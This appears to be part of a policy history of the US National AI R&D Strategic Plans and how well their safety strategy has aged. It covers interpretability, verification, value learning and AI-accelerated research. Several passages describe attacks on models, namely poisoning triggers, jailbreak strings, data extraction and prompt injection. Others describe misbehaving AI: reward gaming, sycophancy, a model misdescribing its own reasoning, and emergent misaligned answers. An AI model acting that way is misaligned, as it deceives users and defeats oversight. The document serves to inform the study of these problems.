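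The National AI Research Institutes are much more clearly linked to the plans. When NSF invited proposals for the institutes in October 2019, it cited the first strategy in that year's plan, on long-term research. NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced the first seven institutes in August 2020, each with about $20 million over five years. By May 2023 there were 25, working on subjects from weather forecasting to farming, and the government and its partners had committed nearly $500 million.

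Even here, the plan gave NSF an official justification for an idea that researchers were already promoting. Yolanda Gil, the AAAI president whose name is on the society's 2018 response, also led a research roadmap that proposed national AI research centres, and the 2019 committee cited that project too.

DataComp, built in 2023, shows what the institutes can add. It is an open alternative to the images and captions behind CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image recognition model, which OpenAI had not released. Researchers from many organisations, some of them supported by the NSF institute for the foundations of machine learning, collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs and invited others to compete at choosing the best ones for training. With their own selection, they trained a model that scored 79.2% on the ImageNet test without using its labelled training images, 3.7 percentage points better than OpenAI's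 version with the same training method and amount of computing. Stability AI, a company, provided some of the computers.

### The overdue fourth edition

In April 2025, NITRD asked for ideas on a replacement plan. It stressed the federal government's "unique role" in AI research and said it would also consider comments already submitted for the AI Action Plan. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) reported that the topics included AI designs "beyond deep learning", new hardware, standards, security, and systems that would make American workers more productive. The administration's Action Plan, published in July, also called for a new R&D strategic plan to continue fostering "the next generation of AI breakthroughs".

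There was no sign of a new edition by early December 2026, about seven months after the legal deadline. The White House list of OSTP announcements from late May to the end of October does not include one. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reported that OSTP still owed an AI plan in August, but that is a separate document. It is one of the more detailed strategies for individual technologies that OSTP and the National Security Council had promised would follow the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026).

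Meanwhile, the administration has set priorities by other means. AI and quantum computing led its research budget memorandum for fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In July 2026 it announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. On the same day, its senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

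The council's May 2026 budget supplement gives the best indication of what a new edition might change. It ties AI research spending to the Action Plan and lists six areas of focus, most of them familiar from the old strategies. Ethics no longer has a heading, and workforce training appears under a separate education programme. International partnerships remain if they advance American security, competitiveness and influence. The council also reused much of the 2023 summary of Strategy 1, including its list of basic AI abilities such as perception, learning and reasoning, but changed the end of the sentence from a call to "measure and manage risks associated with generative AI" to one to make AI "more efficient and robust".

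## What did the safety and security strategy ask for, and how has it aged?

Strategy 4 of NITRD's 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* starts from the rule that before people use an AI system widely, someone should have good grounds for thinking it will work safely, securely and under control. The task force gave four reasons why this is hard, taken from a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems. That source may be why the list suits robots and vehicles better than software that writes text.

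- Complex environments: engineers cannot test a system in every situation it will meet. A delivery robot that has only ever crossed dry pavements may not cope with a flood.
- Emergent behaviour: a system that keeps learning after release may behave in ways nobody planned. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had it posting racist messages.
- Goal misspecification: the goal that programmers write down may differ from the one they have in mind. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program playing a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program circled endlessly, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race.
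- Human-machine interaction: safety can depend on what people do. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the person employed to watch the road was looking at a phone.

The description of emergent behaviour has aged worst, because the task force tied it to learning after deployment. Most language models stop learning when their training ends, and many of their unexpected behaviours come from that training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, which nobody had trained it to say. An engineer who followed the 2016 description would have looked for such behaviour after deployment, too late to catch it before the model was released.

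### Explanations and trust

The task force wanted AI systems that were "intrinsically capable of explaining" their results. It pointed out that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, have explanations built in but are usually less accurate than other methods.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 with much the same goal. In 2019, the National Science and Technology Council described the programme's aim as making systems easier to explain without losing accuracy, so that people could understand them and trust them to the right degree. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and helped most when the AI was wrong. The programme found no method that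 worked for every user and every system.

Later, people could simply ask a language model to explain its answer, but the explanation was hard to trust. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. Some pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while others worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

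This kind of work, called interpretability, lets researchers compare a model's account of itself with what happened inside it, which they could not do for systems like these in 2016. It is still patchy, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The task force listed what people value in complex systems they already trust, such as a car's manual controls: being able to see how the system works, believe its outputs, check it, depend on it and take back control. It also expected operators to spend time learning a system's limits. When chatbots reached the public, users had almost no such training. The 2023 plan noted that "non-technical users" were increasingly using AI models.

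### Attacks on machine learning

In 2016 the task force wrote a short passage on attacks, such as contaminating training data or wearing prosthetics to fool face recognition. The 2019 committee expanded it, explaining that attackers can make an AI system do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing or reveal the wrong thing:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier took it for a speed limit sign.
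- In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from. The attacker can plant a hidden trigger, so that the system behaves normally until it meets a particular word or image.
- In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private training data. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures of people's faces from a face recognition system.

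The 2019 plan says that technical solutions "remain elusive". It calls for developers to consider safety at every stage, from collecting data to monitoring a system in use, and objects to the phrase "safety by design" because it might suggest that only designers need to worry about safety. The 2023 plan also calls for safety at every stage, but it brings back the phrase, saying that safety by design "must" be part of federal research.

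Three programmes addressed these attacks. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced two of them in December 2018. Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) aimed to stop models from leaking their training data, and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) looked for hidden triggers in finished models. DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019 to find defences that would work against many kinds of attack. NIST ran public test rounds for TrojAI, first on image classifiers and later also on language models.

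The section on attacks has aged better than most of Strategy 4, because all three threats also apply to language models, which the committee didn't discuss. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues generated strings of odd-looking text that got ChatGPT and other chatbots to answer harmful requests. The same year Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in a language model, and that poisoning larger models did not take more.

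The 2023 plan omits prompt injection, an important attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI system that reads them obeys. Researchers had named the problem by September 2022, but the plan mentions only "input data manipulation" in general.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

The 2016 plan distinguished verification, which shows that a system meets a formal specification, from validation, which shows that it meets its users' needs. The 2019 plan called for "provable robustness guarantees" against whole classes of attackers. The 2023 plan called for formal verification again, and for an answer to the more basic question of how much testing is enough for a system that nobody can fully explain.

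Researchers did produce some guarantees, for small systems or narrow properties. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved facts about neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with only 300 units. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues built an image classifier and, for 49% of test images, could guarantee with very high probability that its correct answer would stay the same after any sufficiently small change to the image. A developer could not use either kind of guarantee to determine whether a chatbot will help someone commit a crime.

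The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude suggests that finding proofs may no longer be the main obstacle. But a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has defined mathematically what it means for a general-purpose assistant to behave well.

Developers have turned to a weaker standard, the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

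### The paragraph on long-term safety

The 2016 plan's passage on long-term safety is two sentences long. AI systems "may eventually" become capable of recursive self-improvement, it begins, meaning that software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. The task force then asked for four things:

- self-monitoring, to check that a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals;
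- confinement, to keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system works out what its users value or intend;
- value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification", so that a system could rewrite itself without losing its values.

This was unusual language for a government research plan, especially since the companion policy report advised that such distant worries should hardly affect current policy. The two documents are compatible, because officials can fund research on a problem they don't think needs rules yet.

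The task force drew on people already working on the subject. A footnote to its list of research lines cites four works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had published that June. The paper uses an imaginary cleaning robot to describe practical problems, such as knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. Another of the four is Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of ways to avoid catastrophe from general AI. It discusses confinement and formal verification, and looks like a closer source for the long-term paragraph.

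The 2019 committee reprinted the paragraph word for word. It corrected the footnote, where the 2016 plan had shortened Sotala's name to "K. S.", so somebody had looked at the references.

In its new text, the committee usefully added that safety methods "must scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". It also wanted safety measures that human evaluators could understand. These aims conflict once AI systems do work that the evaluators cannot judge, and the committee did not suggest how to reconcile them.

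### Value learning and human feedback

Of the four requests, value learning has had the most success. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to what they wanted. A model learned to predict people's choices, and the robot learned to do what the model scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula. Christiano and his coauthor Amodei had both helped write *Concrete Problems*.

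OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

But learning what people approve of is only a rough substitute for learning what they value. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People often like agreement, so a system trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. This is the goal misspecification described in the 2016 plan, except that the faulty goal comes from ratings instead of a programmer's instructions. The task force chose a topic that became central to the industry, but the resulting method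 does not reliably infer what users intend.

### The 2023 rewrite

The National Science and Technology Council's 2023 update replaced the old sections of Strategy 4 with two new ones, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", and moved most of the discussion of explainability to Strategy 3. The new text covers red teaming, in which trusted people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the risk that attackers will tamper with the few software tools that most AI developers use. It also calls for giving more researchers access to large models, so that people outside the companies that build them can study their safety.

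The team defined safety as guarding against new harm from a system, and security as monitoring the system's integrity. It took the definitions from a workshop report and said they matched NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which had come out four months earlier. The framework gives organisations a process for managing risks, including a step for measuring them, while the plan asks for research into how to measure them, since many of the necessary tests do not exist. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so it does not answer the team's question about how much testing is enough either.

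The 2023 update is the only edition whose safety strategy names "existential risk", which it links to general AI that might arise "through self-modifying AI or other means". It also warns that society could come to depend on AI in ways that cause large and unpredictable harm. But it covers these risks in three sentences and drops the 2016 plan's list of research topics, saying only that the risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research".

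The same passage lists specification gaming among the long-term risks. A system games its specification when it meets the numerical target without doing the intended task, as the boat-racing program did. The 2016 task force had treated this as an existing problem, and by 2023 researchers had collected dozens of examples.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2016 recursive self-improvement was hypothetical. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up research there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding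 Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

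People draw different conclusions from these results. Because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the speed-up compounds and that progress on well-defined tasks carries over to messier work, and there is little evidence for either. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

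They also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company sets that threshold at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI plausibly caused the increase. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

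The words "may eventually" have held up well, but the process looks different from the one the task force described, in which a program rewrites its own software. At Anthropic, AI helps people build the next model. A value framework that survives self-modification would not be enough here, because the next model gets its values from its own training. Developers need to know whether that training, which an earlier model may have helped design, will produce the values they want, but nobody can prove that it will.

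The other requests look more practical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats confinement as a normal safeguard during research. OpenAI also tests the alignment of models its own staff use and closely monitors their behaviour. This serves the purpose the task force intended for self-monitoring, though OpenAI does not leave the model to check itself.

### Did naming the problem lead to funding?

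Federal budget tables do not separate safety research from other AI research, so there is no reliable total for safety spending. Judging by individual programmes, agencies seem to have funded this research fastest when they needed the results for their own work. Defence and intelligence agencies paid for XAI, SAILS, TrojAI and GARD because adversaries will attack their systems and their staff must decide whether to trust those systems. No agency had a comparable need for research on value alignment.

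The clearest civilian example is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which sought mathematical or experimental evidence that machine-learning systems would behave safely. NSF invited proposals in early 2023, shortly before the 2023 update and more than six years after the first plan. It offered $20 million over two years, some of it from two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In October 2023 it announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million. Several funded work on robots, vehicles and other physical systems, which is closer to the dangers listed in the 2016 plan than to that plan's paragraph on the long term.

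The NSF programme's budget of about $10 million a year was equivalent to roughly a quarter of one per cent of federal AI research spending in fiscal 2024. Other federal projects also dealt with safety, so the total share spent on it was higher. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, twice what the NSF programme had offered in total.

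The plans may have helped by giving officials a document to cite when they proposed such work. But the long-term paragraph had been in the plans since 2016 without leading to a programme of this kind, and philanthropic money seems a more likely cause. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack but, like the three R&D plans, it could not fund one.
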